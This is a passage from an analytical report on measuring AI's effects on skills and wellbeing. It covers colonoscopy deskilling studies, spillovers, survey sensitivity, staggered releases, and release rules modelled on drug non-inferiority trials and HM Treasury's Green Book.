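For people who already have a skill, the risk is losing it by relying too much on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about this. The best-known evidence that they might be right comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

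*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

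All the doctors started working with AI, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal changes, longer-term trends and other differences between patients as possible explanations. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI arrived and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI.

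The results on days with AI add to the doubt. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports a detection rate of 25.3% on those days, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the AI was helping, something other than lost skill may have lowered detection on all days. Alternatively, the AI may have been of little use, and the doctors may have become less careful whether it was on or off.

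A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill in doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth (polyp) of at least 5 millimetres.

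| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Their later rate was higher than their first, though only very slightly after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible.

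Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more like a bad habit than a lost skill. But the Norwegian study has no comparison group either. Its less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and might have improved more if they had not used AI.

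### When losing a skill does no harm

Measuring only the skill that a tool takes over would miss what its users gain. Few people can still do long division quickly, and few mind, because calculators took over a dull task and left them more time to decide what to calculate. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for medicine in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who no longer have to watch for every growth can pay more attention to hidden areas and to what to do next.

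This is often a good argument, but it depends on the tool being there when people need it. The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of how much that matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. Suppose it does that when it is on, and that doctors who are used to it do 6 points worse when it is off. If *a* is the share of colonoscopies with AI, patients as a whole break even when

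8.1 × a = 6.0 × (1 − a)

a = 6.0 / 14.1 ≈ 43%

If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that has AI on 98% of the time would still do much better with it than without it, but one that has it on a third of the time would do worse. The 8.1-point gain from AI may be too high, because doctors in the comparison groups of those trials may have already become worse at working without AI. If that lowered their rates by 6 points, AI adds only 2.1 points to what doctors originally achieved, and a hospital has to have it on 74% of the time to break even.

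The argument is also weaker when people have to check the tool's work. A calculator is almost never wrong, so its users don't need to be able to redo the sum, but GPT Base was wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, and for many tasks a second AI may be a better checker than a person. But someone who signs off a diagnosis or a bridge design is still responsible for it, and the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors.

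The view that losing skills is harmless is hardest to defend for beginners. A doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies and lost some skill can probably regain it with practice. A trainee who has always had AI may never learn to recognize a growth that the software hasn't marked, which some medical educators call "never-skilling". Neely argues that calculators carried out a skill people already had, whereas generative AI does the work for people who have never learned it. That contrast is slightly overstated, since children use calculators too, but schools usually teach arithmetic first, and few workplaces have an equivalent rule for AI.

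### A test that developers could run

A developer can't test every skill, so it should pick a few that many people use its model for, that still matter when AI is unavailable or wrong, and that examiners can grade consistently. The table lists four suggestions.

| Skill | Test without AI |
|---|---|
| Writing | Argue a case in 400 words from three short sources |
| Programming | Find and fix the errors in unfamiliar code |
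| Working with numbers | Find the mistakes in a small budget |
| Judgement in one profession | Assess 20 past cases with known outcomes |

Volunteers would take the tests at the start and again after three to six months, with new questions of similar difficulty the second time. Each time, they would predict their unaided score, then do some tasks with AI and some without. This would give all three measures for the same people. Volunteers should know in advance when the AI will be off and get a few warm-up questions, so that surprise doesn't lower their scores.

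The unaided part of a skill test needs supervision. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens. Without supervision, people could use the model during the "unaided" test, and the developer could easily conclude from their results that the model does no harm.

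The comparison group depends on the decision. To judge a new model, the developer could add these tests to the early-access trial described in the last section. To judge a feature, it could randomly assign people to a version that starts with hints or one that starts with answers. Fan proposes experiments of this kind, linked to usage records that people have agreed to share. Neither comparison measures the effect of using AI at all, which would require a group that goes without it for months.

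The test at the start reduces the number of people that the trial needs. If people's first and final scores have a correlation *r*, the earlier rule of thumb for each group becomes

n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) / d²

With a correlation of 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 820 people in each group instead of 1,600. Novices and experts need separate results, so the trial needs four groups, or about 3,300 people. If 31% drop out, as in the GCSE trial, the developer has to recruit about 4,700. It should also compare who dropped out of each group, and retest some people after a few weeks without AI to see whether any loss of skill fades.

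The developer should define novices and experts before the trial starts, for example by years of practice. Suppose one user in five is a novice, and novices lose 0.30 SD while experts lose nothing. The average loss is only 0.06 SD, which a trial of this size could miss and most people would ignore anyway. Separate results for each group would give the developer a good reason to try hints as the default for novices and leave the experts' version unchanged.

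## Moving from effects on users to effects on society

Multiplying a model's effect on loneliness or skill in a trial by the number of users gives its effect on society only if one person's use doesn't affect anyone else. If half of the evening student's study group switch to AI tutors and stop coming, the group may disband, and the other half will lose it without having used AI.

### What a trial of users leaves out

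An effect of one person's use on people who did not choose it is called a spillover. Suppose a share *s* of the population uses a model. Let U be the change in an average user's wellbeing compared with a world in which nobody has the model, and N the same change for a non-user. The average effect on society is

E = s × U + (1 − s) × N

A trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, in a world where others are already using it. It therefore estimates the difference between the two groups, T = U − N. Substituting this into the first formula gives

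E = s × T + N

Multiplying the trial's result by the share of users gives the right answer only if N is zero. Two invented examples show how large the error can be otherwise.

In the first, a trial finds that people with a companion chatbot are 0.05 SD lonelier than people without one. But some people in the comparison group have friends who now spend their evenings with chatbots, which has made the group 0.03 SD lonelier than it would otherwise be. If half the population uses the chatbot, multiplying the trial result by that share gives an average increase in loneliness of 0.025 SD. The true increase is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.055 SD, so the estimate from the trial understates the harm to society by more than half.

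In the second, 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them get an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers hire 60 people with the tool and 40 without it, so the tool seems to raise a person's chance of getting a job by 4 percentage points. But there are still only 100 jobs, so users gain 2 points, non-users lose 2, and total employment doesn't change. Here the trial overstates the benefit, unless the tool also helps employers choose better people.

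Jobs can produce the opposite error too. A trial with experienced programmers would record the hours they save, but would not show whether their company then decided not to hire a graduate. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026) reports that employment among younger workers in fields exposed to AI is already declining. AI may not be the only cause, but a trial limited to users could not detect its part in the decline.

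Norms also change. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 75% of employees said they were expected to use AI at work at least weekly, and 44% daily. Once a manager expects AI-assisted speed, an employee who stops using AI may feel worse because she is falling behind. A deactivation experiment would measure her distress as a benefit of AI, although she might have been happy before the expectation existed. The product traps described earlier work similarly.

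Some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. If 5% of a class use AI to write essays, the teacher can keep setting essays as homework. If 95% do, she may replace them with supervised exams, which the other 5% must also sit. A small trial before launch could not show this, because U and N both change as the share of users grows.

### What population surveys can pick up

Surveys of whole populations include non-users, so they can in principle capture spillovers. Some ask people how their lives are going without mentioning AI, and others ask directly about technology. The table shows the smallest change in an average that each survey could reliably detect between two waves of the same size. The figures use the earlier formula for trials, d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and assume simple random samples, so the smallest detectable changes would really be somewhat larger.

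| Source | People | What it covers | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US wellbeing index | 22,125 interviews in 2025 | Ratings of current and future life | 0.03 SD |
| OECD and Cisco poll | About 1,000 in most of its 14 countries | Use of technology, wellbeing and opinions | 0.13 SD in one country |
| Global Pulse | Over 6,000 in seven rounds, 70 countries | Use of AI, trust and expected effects | About 0.14 SD worldwide |
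| MIT survey | 1,025 Americans | Use of AI, flourishing and AI's perceived influence | 0.12 SD |

National wellbeing surveys are the most sensitive of these, but it is hard to identify causes from them. Gallup found that the share of Americans who were optimistic about their future lives fell by 3.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. AI might have contributed to this large drop, but so might politics or the cost of living.

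The OECD poll connects wellbeing with technology more directly, because the same people answer questions about both. *New data for measuring the impact of new technologies on people's well-being* (Zarnic, 2025) found that people with more than five hours of recreational screen time a day were more likely to report low life satisfaction. The link was stronger among students and unemployed people. Someone who has lost a job, however, has more free time and a good reason to be dissatisfied, so the poll can identify groups worth studying but can't measure how much harm screen time does.

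The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs the Global Pulse survey every two months. It tracks how AI is spreading, how much people trust it and how they expect it to affect their lives (Jackson, *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*). Running it this often is useful because a question about whether employers expect staff to use AI could reveal a new norm within months. The survey is much less useful for comparing countries, because if its 6,000 respondents were spread evenly, each round would reach about a dozen people in each country.

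### Asking people about AI's influence

MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of its 1,025 respondents called AI's overall influence on their life positive. The figure was 64% for work and 67% for personal life. About 4% reported a negative influence in each case.

Other surveys from the same year give a very different impression. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a poll of 2,177 American citizens, 30% said AI had been positive for their own lives and 26% said it had been negative.

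The MIT respondents may have been keener on AI than most people, but a sample of only chatbot users would probably not explain the whole gap. About 49% of American adults used chatbots at the time, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Even if all of YouGov's positive answers came from chatbot users, only about 61% of them would have been positive. Differences in question wording and answer options may explain some of the rest. In *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, Poonsiriwong describes the MIT survey as a pilot, and applying its 79% figure to the whole country would be risky.

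A question about "overall influence" also lets people answer about whatever comes to mind first, which may be usefulness. Pew asked chatbot users about separate parts of their lives:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How happy you are | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Your relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

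Someone who finds AI very helpful at work and notices no other effect could honestly call its influence positive. Her answer would not show whether she sees less of her colleagues.

More fundamentally, people can't know how lonely or skilled they would be now without AI. The OECD's question about relationships has the same problem. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results when it hadn't, even though they were judging only a single lesson. Small effects are even harder for people to judge. If chatbots lowered every user's life satisfaction by 0.04 points out of 10, most users would presumably tick "neither", so we would expect a result like the 74% in Pew's survey.

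Spillovers are almost impossible for the people affected to report. A woman whose friend has stopped calling may not know that the friend now talks to a chatbot. People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". Lau and Nugroho (2026) report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that when Gallup tested questions on 48 people in four countries, participants mostly thought of chatbots and often left out AI in search tools or business systems. Some also wanted to separate AI's effects on themselves from its effects on others. One British participant was not very worried personally but feared for people early in their careers.

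The same split appears in larger polls. YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI had been bad for society, while 26% thought it had been bad for them. This may be because people can see spillovers that questions about their own lives don't cover, or because they have read a lot of alarming news, but the poll doesn't show which.

To measure AI's influence, researchers need to ask everyone the same questions about their lives, preferably before mentioning AI, and then compare people or places whose access to AI differs for reasons unrelated to their wellbeing. Little research does this. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and wellbeing, found in searches up to the end of 2024. Only 28% were quantitative, and few of the 768 dealt with people's own ratings of their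 lives.

### Why national averages miss a small effect

Suppose a new model changes wellbeing by 0.02 SD among its users, who make up a tenth of the population, and has no spillovers. The national average then moves by

0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 SD

To have an 80% chance of detecting that change between two survey waves, a statistical office would need

n ≈ 15.7 / 0.002² ≈ 3.9 million

respondents in each wave. That is about 177 times as many interviews as Gallup conducted for its American index in the whole of 2025.

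Real surveys need even more people, because they weight some answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 Americans, weighting and other features of the design multiplied the variance by 1.68. The same factor here would raise the required sample from 3.9 million to 6.6 million. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce it to about 1.6 million before weighting, if their two answers had a correlation of 0.6.

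The number is so large because non-users dilute the effect. When only a tenth of the population uses the model, the average effect across the population is a tenth as large, so the sample has to be a hundred times as large. A trial among users alone needs only the 39,000 people per group calculated earlier for an effect of 0.02 SD.

Such a small change could still matter. If the SD of life satisfaction is 2 points, 0.002 SD is 0.004 points. In a country with 50 million adults, that adds up to 200,000 WELLBYs over a year, or £2.6 billion at the British Treasury's basic value per WELLBY. A loss of that size could go unnoticed in the national figures.

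Surveying more people would not separate AI's effect on wellbeing from other causes. In the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* (2026), average British life satisfaction fell from 7.54 in 2022 to 7.45 in 2023. That ordinary change of 0.09 points is more than twenty times the 0.004 points in the example. If every adult in Britain answered the survey, the average would be almost exact, but nobody could tell from it how much of the change came from AI.

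An average that hasn't changed is equally hard to interpret. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (June 2026) found no change in personal wellbeing compared with a year earlier. AI may have had little effect, it may have helped some people and harmed others, or something else may have hidden its effect.

### Facebook's spread across American colleges

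Comparing places that get a product at different times can avoid many of these problems. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a college that had access, so those at other colleges had to wait.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They found many of the dates in archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had joined. They used the survey to build an index of poor mental health, which covered symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety as well as treatment for depression.

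Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the index rises from 0.10 to 0.25 at a college that gets Facebook, and from 0 to 0.06 over the same period at one still waiting. The estimated effect is

(0.25 − 0.10) − (0.06 − 0) = 0.09

Subtracting each college's starting point removes lasting differences between the two, such as one having more anxious students. Subtracting the second college's change removes the effects of events common to both, such as a recession.

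Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues put this at 22% of the effect of losing a job. They also estimate that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from 25%. The harm was greater among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus and missed out on its social life.

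The survey didn't record who had a Facebook account, so the estimate covers everyone at the college, including the roughly 15% who hadn't joined. This is an advantage here because the estimate includes spillovers, though it can't separate them from the direct effect on users.

Facebook's arrival at colleges had an effect of 0.07 SD on severe depression, close to the 0.09 SD effect on feeling depressed that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid individuals to leave Facebook. If other people's use caused most of the harm, Facebook's arrival at a whole college should have had a much larger effect than one person leaving. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that direct use may explain most of the harm, but they warn that the two studies differ in period, population and method. Spillovers are possible in any social product, but this comparison is a reason not to assume they are always large.

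The result depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that mental health would have changed by the same amount at colleges that got Facebook earlier and colleges that got it later if Facebook had never arrived. Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health.

The researchers checked the assumption in several ways. Colleges showed no clear divergence before they got Facebook, and allowing groups of colleges to follow different straight-line trends only reduced the estimate to 0.077 SD. They also compared students at the same college at the same time who had been exposed to Facebook for different periods because they had enrolled in different years.

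Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, remained unconvinced. The cleanest comparisons are between the first colleges to join, such as Harvard and Duke, and the last group, which included many community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and colleagues replied that Facebook may have done more harm at the first colleges, where students were more vulnerable and had it for longer. That could be true, but Eckles points out that students at higher risk of mental illness might also have followed a different trend without Facebook. He accepts that the gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance, and praises the design for capturing the effects of friends' use.

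The study also shows how much precision this method loses. With about 360,000 responses in the main analysis, a simple comparison of two random halves would have a standard error of about 0.003 SD. The actual standard error was ten times as large, at 0.033, mainly because Facebook arrived at whole colleges at a time and students at the same college share many other influences. With a standard error of that size, a study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 SD but would usually miss one of 0.02.

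### Could developers stagger AI releases?

Without a staggered release, researchers have to rely on existing differences in AI use. In early 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3% in the United States, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). But these countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their wellbeing to reveal much about AI's effects.

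Differences within countries can be more useful. *Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, 2026) uses local internet speeds to estimate the effect of internet use on wellbeing in 30 European countries. This works if speed affects wellbeing only by changing how people use the internet, which is doubtful where faster connections also bring better jobs.

A developer could improve on the Facebook study by choosing at random which regions get a new model first. Early and late regions would then differ only by chance, which would remove the study's main weakness. The developer could then survey users and non-users in both groups of regions.

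Leakage would be a serious problem. Facebook could check college email addresses, but people could get around a regional restriction by travelling, borrowing an account or disguising their location online. Suppose 40% of people in the early regions use the model, and 10% in the late regions use it before its release there. If using it harms people by 0.10 SD and there are no spillovers, the difference between regions is 0.03 SD, compared with 0.04 SD without leakage, and the study needs nearly 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

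People in regions that get the model later would have other chatbots, whereas Facebook had very few close substitutes at the time. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of one new model relative to its rivals, which is relevant to a release decision but probably much smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

Effects can also cross regional borders. Suppose firms in the early region use the model to win 100 extra contracts, 60 of them from firms in the late region. The difference between the regions is 160 contracts, but the country has gained only 40. This kind of displacement makes the measured effect too large. Leakage of the model makes it too small, but the two errors may not cancel out.

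Schools, universities and workplaces are more practical than regions, because they already manage accounts and many of a person's daily contacts are in the same place. The number of institutions matters more than the number of people. If each school has *m* participants and a share ρ of the variation in their answers lies between schools, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

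With 100 students in each school and ρ at 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 47 schools in each group, and 0.05 SD about 187. An effect of 0.02 SD would take nearly 1,200, which is more than most developers could recruit.

The developer could measure spillovers directly by adding a third group of schools, where a random half of the students would get access. Comparing the other half with students in schools where nobody had access would give N, the effect on non-users, at that level of use. The developer could repeat this with different shares of students to see whether the effect grows as use becomes more common.

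A staggered release has to last long enough for habits to change, and the harm from Facebook seemed to grow over several semesters. But OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in about two months. Holding back a single feature, such as a companion mode, for a school year therefore seems more realistic than holding back every new model for that long.

Some people would still have to wait for something that might help them, while others would face its risks first. A lottery among schools that agree to take part is easier to defend than starting with rich cities. Starting with rich cities would also bring back the problem of unequal trends. But students who know they lost the lottery may feel cheated and rate their lives lower, making the feature look better than it is. If the developer compensates them with a better version of its existing chatbot, the schools that wait are no longer an ordinary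 comparison group. Promising them longer free access after the study would interfere less with the comparison, though some disappointment would probably still affect their answers.

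## Combining wellbeing with capability and safety evidence in one decision

Even a well-run staggered release gives a developer only an estimate, for example that a new model lowers its users' life satisfaction by 0.03 SD. The people deciding on the release also have capability scores and safety results, which are in different units. They need a rule for how the estimate can affect their decision, preferably written before the results arrive.

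A developer or a government could handle wellbeing evidence in one of three ways. It could publish the evidence and leave the release decision unchanged. It could set a limit on harm, and stop or narrow any release that might exceed it. Or it could weigh all the benefits against all the harms and release the model if the benefits are greater.

### What each rule requires

Reporting needs the least evidence. Even a correlation, or a survey with many missing replies, is worth publishing if the developer explains its weaknesses, because nobody has to act on it. Most current practice is reporting, including OpenAI's published mental health scores. If a harm goes undetected, or the company finds it and does nothing, users and the people around them suffer. Reporting would be more useful if leaders also had to publish their reasons for releasing the model, because outsiders could then challenge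 those reasons.

A limit needs better evidence because it can keep a product from people who want it. The developer has to compare the new model with what people would otherwise use, ideally in a randomized trial, on an indicator it chose in advance. When the evidence is weak, the burden of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. If critics have to show that the harm exceeds the limit, the release goes ahead and users bear the risk. If the developer has to show that the harm is below the limit, it may have to delay a good model, losing sales and making the people the model would have helped wait.

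A full weighing requires an estimate of every important benefit and harm, for users and non-users, and a way to compare them. Errors mainly hurt people whose losses the calculation misses. But even an accurate total can hide large losses to a small group. For example, a model might raise the life satisfaction of 9.9 million people by 0.02 points and lower that of 100,000 others by a full point. The gains come to 198,000 WELLBYs and the losses to 100,000, so the model passes. But each of the 100,000 loses more than twice as much life satisfaction as people typically lose through unemployment, not counting the effect of lost wages.

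### Why catastrophic risks usually stay out of the trade-off

Developers usually set separate thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they have good reasons not to weigh these risks against users' wellbeing.

One reason is that the answer would depend almost entirely on a probability nobody knows. American users gain an estimated $172 billion a year from AI. If a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a hypothetical disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the expected cost would be $100 billion, which is less than that benefit. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $1 trillion, which is much more. The expected cost equals the benefit at about 1 in 580, and no current test can measure the chance of a disaster that precisely. HM Treasury's guidance on public spending similarly warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme outcomes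 such as a pandemic.

Another reason is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, and its victims would include many people who never used the model and gained nothing from it.

A threshold is also a trade-off. A company that releases a model with some remaining risk has in effect decided that the benefits are worth it, and a threshold that is too strict could delay a model that would speed up medical research. This is a good reason to debate where the thresholds should be, but it would be reckless to release a model that fails a weapons test on the grounds that its users feel less lonely.

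Wellbeing evidence should therefore count only for models that meet the safety thresholds. Capability scores can help the developer decide what to measure next. For example, a large improvement in a model's essay writing is a reason to test what students learn, but it doesn't by itself show that they benefit.

### Limits in drug approval

Drug regulators have long experience with limits of this kind. They decide whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its side effects for patients with a particular condition. If a good treatment already exists, the company may run a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, the company sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening that it and the regulator will accept. It must then show that the new drug isn't worse than the existing one by more than this margin. They usually accept some worsening because the new drug is better in another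 way, such as being cheaper or easier to take.

The US Food and Drug Administration has also used a looser limit before approval and a stricter one afterwards. In 2008, after concerns that a diabetes drug caused heart attacks, it told makers of new diabetes drugs to measure the risk to the heart in two steps. Before approval, the 95% confidence interval had to rule out an increase of 80% or more in the risk of events such as heart attacks. If the interval did not also rule out an increase of 30% or more, the company generally had to rule it out in a larger trial after approval. Patients could therefore get the drug while the company gathered more evidence. Several of the trials, though designed to look for harm, found that the drugs protected the heart.

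Developers could copy this two-step approach, but AI models differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. A developer may change its model within a month of release, while a drug's ingredients stay the same for years after approval. A drug trial usually studies one condition, but people use the same chatbot for homework, coding and advice after a breakup. Chatbots can also affect people who don't use them, such as friends whom a user stops calling, whereas most side effects of a drug affect only the patient. Drug companies have years of patent protection in which to earn back the cost of a long trial. They also need approval from an independent regulator, while AI developers make most release decisions themselves.

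### A staged release with a limit

To apply a limit to a staged release, a developer could give the new model to 50,000 randomly chosen users and leave another 50,000 on the old one. After two months, the developer would ask both groups about their life satisfaction. If it had set a margin of −0.05 SD, it would widen the release only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups (new model minus old) lay above that margin.

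The estimated effect is −0.03 SD. If *n* people reply in each group, the lower end of the interval is

−0.03 − 1.96 × √(2/n)

If everyone answers, the interval reaches about −0.042 and the model passes. If only 20% answer, each group has 10,000 replies, the interval reaches about −0.058, and the model fails.

The estimate is the same in both cases, and the model may be too. The second developer fails because it has too little evidence, which gives it a strong incentive to collect more. To pass with this estimate, it needs about 19,200 replies in each group, or a response rate of 38%. Asking everyone the same question before the trial would narrow the interval, but not quite enough to pass. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two answers, the interval for 10,000 replies would still reach −0.052.

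These calculations assume that people who reply are like those who don't. If the effect is −0.03 SD among the 20% who reply but −0.06 among the rest, the true average is

0.2 × (−0.03) + 0.8 × (−0.06) = −0.054

which is worse than the margin. More replies from the same kinds of people would make the interval narrower without correcting this error, and could lead the developer to pass a model that should fail.

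With full replies, the interval runs from −0.042 to −0.018, so the new model almost certainly makes users less satisfied than the old one. It passes only because the developer decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of that size. As with a drug, some other benefit should justify the loss. A failed result wouldn't prove that the harm exceeds the margin. In that case, the developer could keep the release at its present size, collect more replies, or launch the model without the feature it suspects of causing the harm.

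Another weakness is that small losses can add up if the developer compares each model only with the one before. If it releases six models in a year and each lowers satisfaction by 0.03 SD, every one might pass, but the total loss is 0.18 SD. With an SD of 2 points, that is 0.36 points, over three quarters of the estimated effect of unemployment. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials "biocreep". To prevent it, the developer could keep a small group of volunteers on an older model for a year or more and apply the margin to the total change since that model.

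### Weighing in UK public spending

The British government has a well-developed method for weighing benefits against costs, set out in HM Treasury's Green Book. Public bodies must follow it when they propose significant spending, and the government also uses it to assess new regulations. Analysts first discard options that would not meet the proposal's objectives. They put a money value on the effects of the remaining options where they can, describe the other effects in numbers or words, and compare each option with what would happen if the government did nothing new.

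Even then, the Green Book calls for a "balanced judgement" that considers the total alongside risk, effects on different groups, and benefits that nobody can price. A proposal may be worthwhile even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios among the problems to fix. A release committee with a single wellbeing score would probably over-emphasise it too.

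Three of the Treasury's techniques would work well for AI release decisions. The first is the switching value, which is the value an assumption would have to take to reverse the decision. A committee that can't agree on how much harm a little extra loneliness does could calculate how much harm would outweigh the benefits, and then discuss whether that much is plausible.

Analysts can also compare two versions of a project when they can't put a price on an effect. In an example from HM Treasury, a basic flood barrier costs £9 million, and one with a path for walking and cycling costs £10.2 million. The path would make the area easier to use for 20,000 to 22,000 people. Decision-makers then judge whether that benefit is worth the extra £1.2 million. A developer could similarly show how much extra time a study mode takes students and how much it raises their unaided test scores, without converting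 either into money.

The last technique corrects for optimism. In another Treasury example, 80% of participants had finished similar youth programmes, but the analysts assume that only 40% will finish the new one because its participants are harder to reach. AI developers have little record of how the benefits they forecast compare with those they later find, so they would have to start building one.

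The comparison with public spending fails mainly because a company and a government have different duties. The government is supposed to count effects on everyone in the United Kingdom, including people who lose out. A developer answers to its owners and earns money from releasing the model. The Green Book also counts only value to UK residents, while a model may reach most of the world in a day. The Green Book's standard assessment period is ten years, far longer than most models stay in use.

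HM Treasury also allows analysts to treat wellbeing as a constraint, such as a requirement to avoid serious damage to it. Every option then has to meet the requirement, however large its other benefits. A developer could similarly set a limit on severe distress or unwanted dependence and weigh only the versions that stay within it.

### Comparing money with life satisfaction

Weighing all the evidence together requires common units. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates consumer surplus at about $1,494 a year for the average user and $138 for the median user. The Treasury's basic value for a WELLBY is £13,000. Dividing either surplus estimate by the WELLBY value would be wrong, because the estimates are in 2026 dollars and the WELLBY value is in 2019 pounds.

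The exchange rate was $1.3184 to the pound on March 31, 2026, according to FRED's *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate* (2026). At that rate, the surplus is about £1,133 for the average user and £105 for the median user.

The value of a WELLBY has to be updated to the same year. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. GLA Economics' *London's Economy Today* (2026) estimates that British GDP per head grew by 1.0% in 2025, which raises the value of a WELLBY by about 1.3% under the Treasury's formula. Assuming, for illustration, that prices rose by 5% between 2024 and March 2026, a WELLBY was worth about £17,000 by then.

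The loss of life satisfaction that would cancel each benefit is the surplus divided by £17,000:

| | Average user | Median user |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus per year | $1,494 | $138 |
| The same in pounds | £1,133 | £105 |
| Loss that would cancel it | 0.067 points | 0.006 points |
| Loss using the Treasury's high and low values | 0.054 to 0.087 points | 0.005 to 0.008 points |
| Central loss in SDs, if the SD is 2 points | 0.033 SD | 0.003 SD |

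Dividing 1,494 by 13,000 without the conversions gives 0.115 points, which is over 70% too high. Even the corrected figures are rough, because they apply a British value to American users. Americans earn more on average, so they might put a higher money value on a point of satisfaction, in which case a smaller loss of satisfaction would cancel the surplus.

These losses are small compared with the margin of −0.05 SD in the example above. That margin equals 0.1 points, or about £1,700 per user each year, which is more than the average user gains from all AI tools combined. By this standard, it is too generous for a permanent limit. A developer could use it to decide whether to go beyond the first stage, then require a stricter limit of −0.01 SD for the model to stay in wide use. The American regulator likewise set a stricter second limit for diabetes drugs. The developer would need about 157,000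 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the stricter limit with a model that does no harm.

Fully weighing one new model is harder still, because its benefit is only what it adds beyond the alternatives. If that benefit is worth $3 a month, as it might be for the evening student, a loss of about 0.0016 points would cancel it. Detecting a loss that small would take roughly 24 million replies in each group. Few companies could run that survey, and other errors would probably change the results by more than the loss itself.

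The developer also shouldn't simply add the surplus to the WELLBYs. Someone who wants £100 a year to give up a model may want it partly because she expects the model to make her happier. Adding the two figures would then count that happiness twice. HM Treasury expects valuations based on choices to differ from those based on life satisfaction, unless people's choices perfectly match what is best for their wellbeing. It suggests comparing the two figures and asking whether the gap has a plausible explanation.

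Subtracting a harm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the woman expects the model to raise her life satisfaction by 0.002 points, worth £34, but it actually lowers it by 0.003, worth £51. Subtracting £51 from her £100 leaves £49, which still includes £34 for a gain she never got. The correct figure is

£100 − £34 − £51 = £15

This assumes she values her own happiness at the same rate as the Treasury, which she may not. But the example shows why it would help to ask people at the start of a trial how they expect a model to affect them. The developer can then compare their expectations with what happens, and correct only for the difference.

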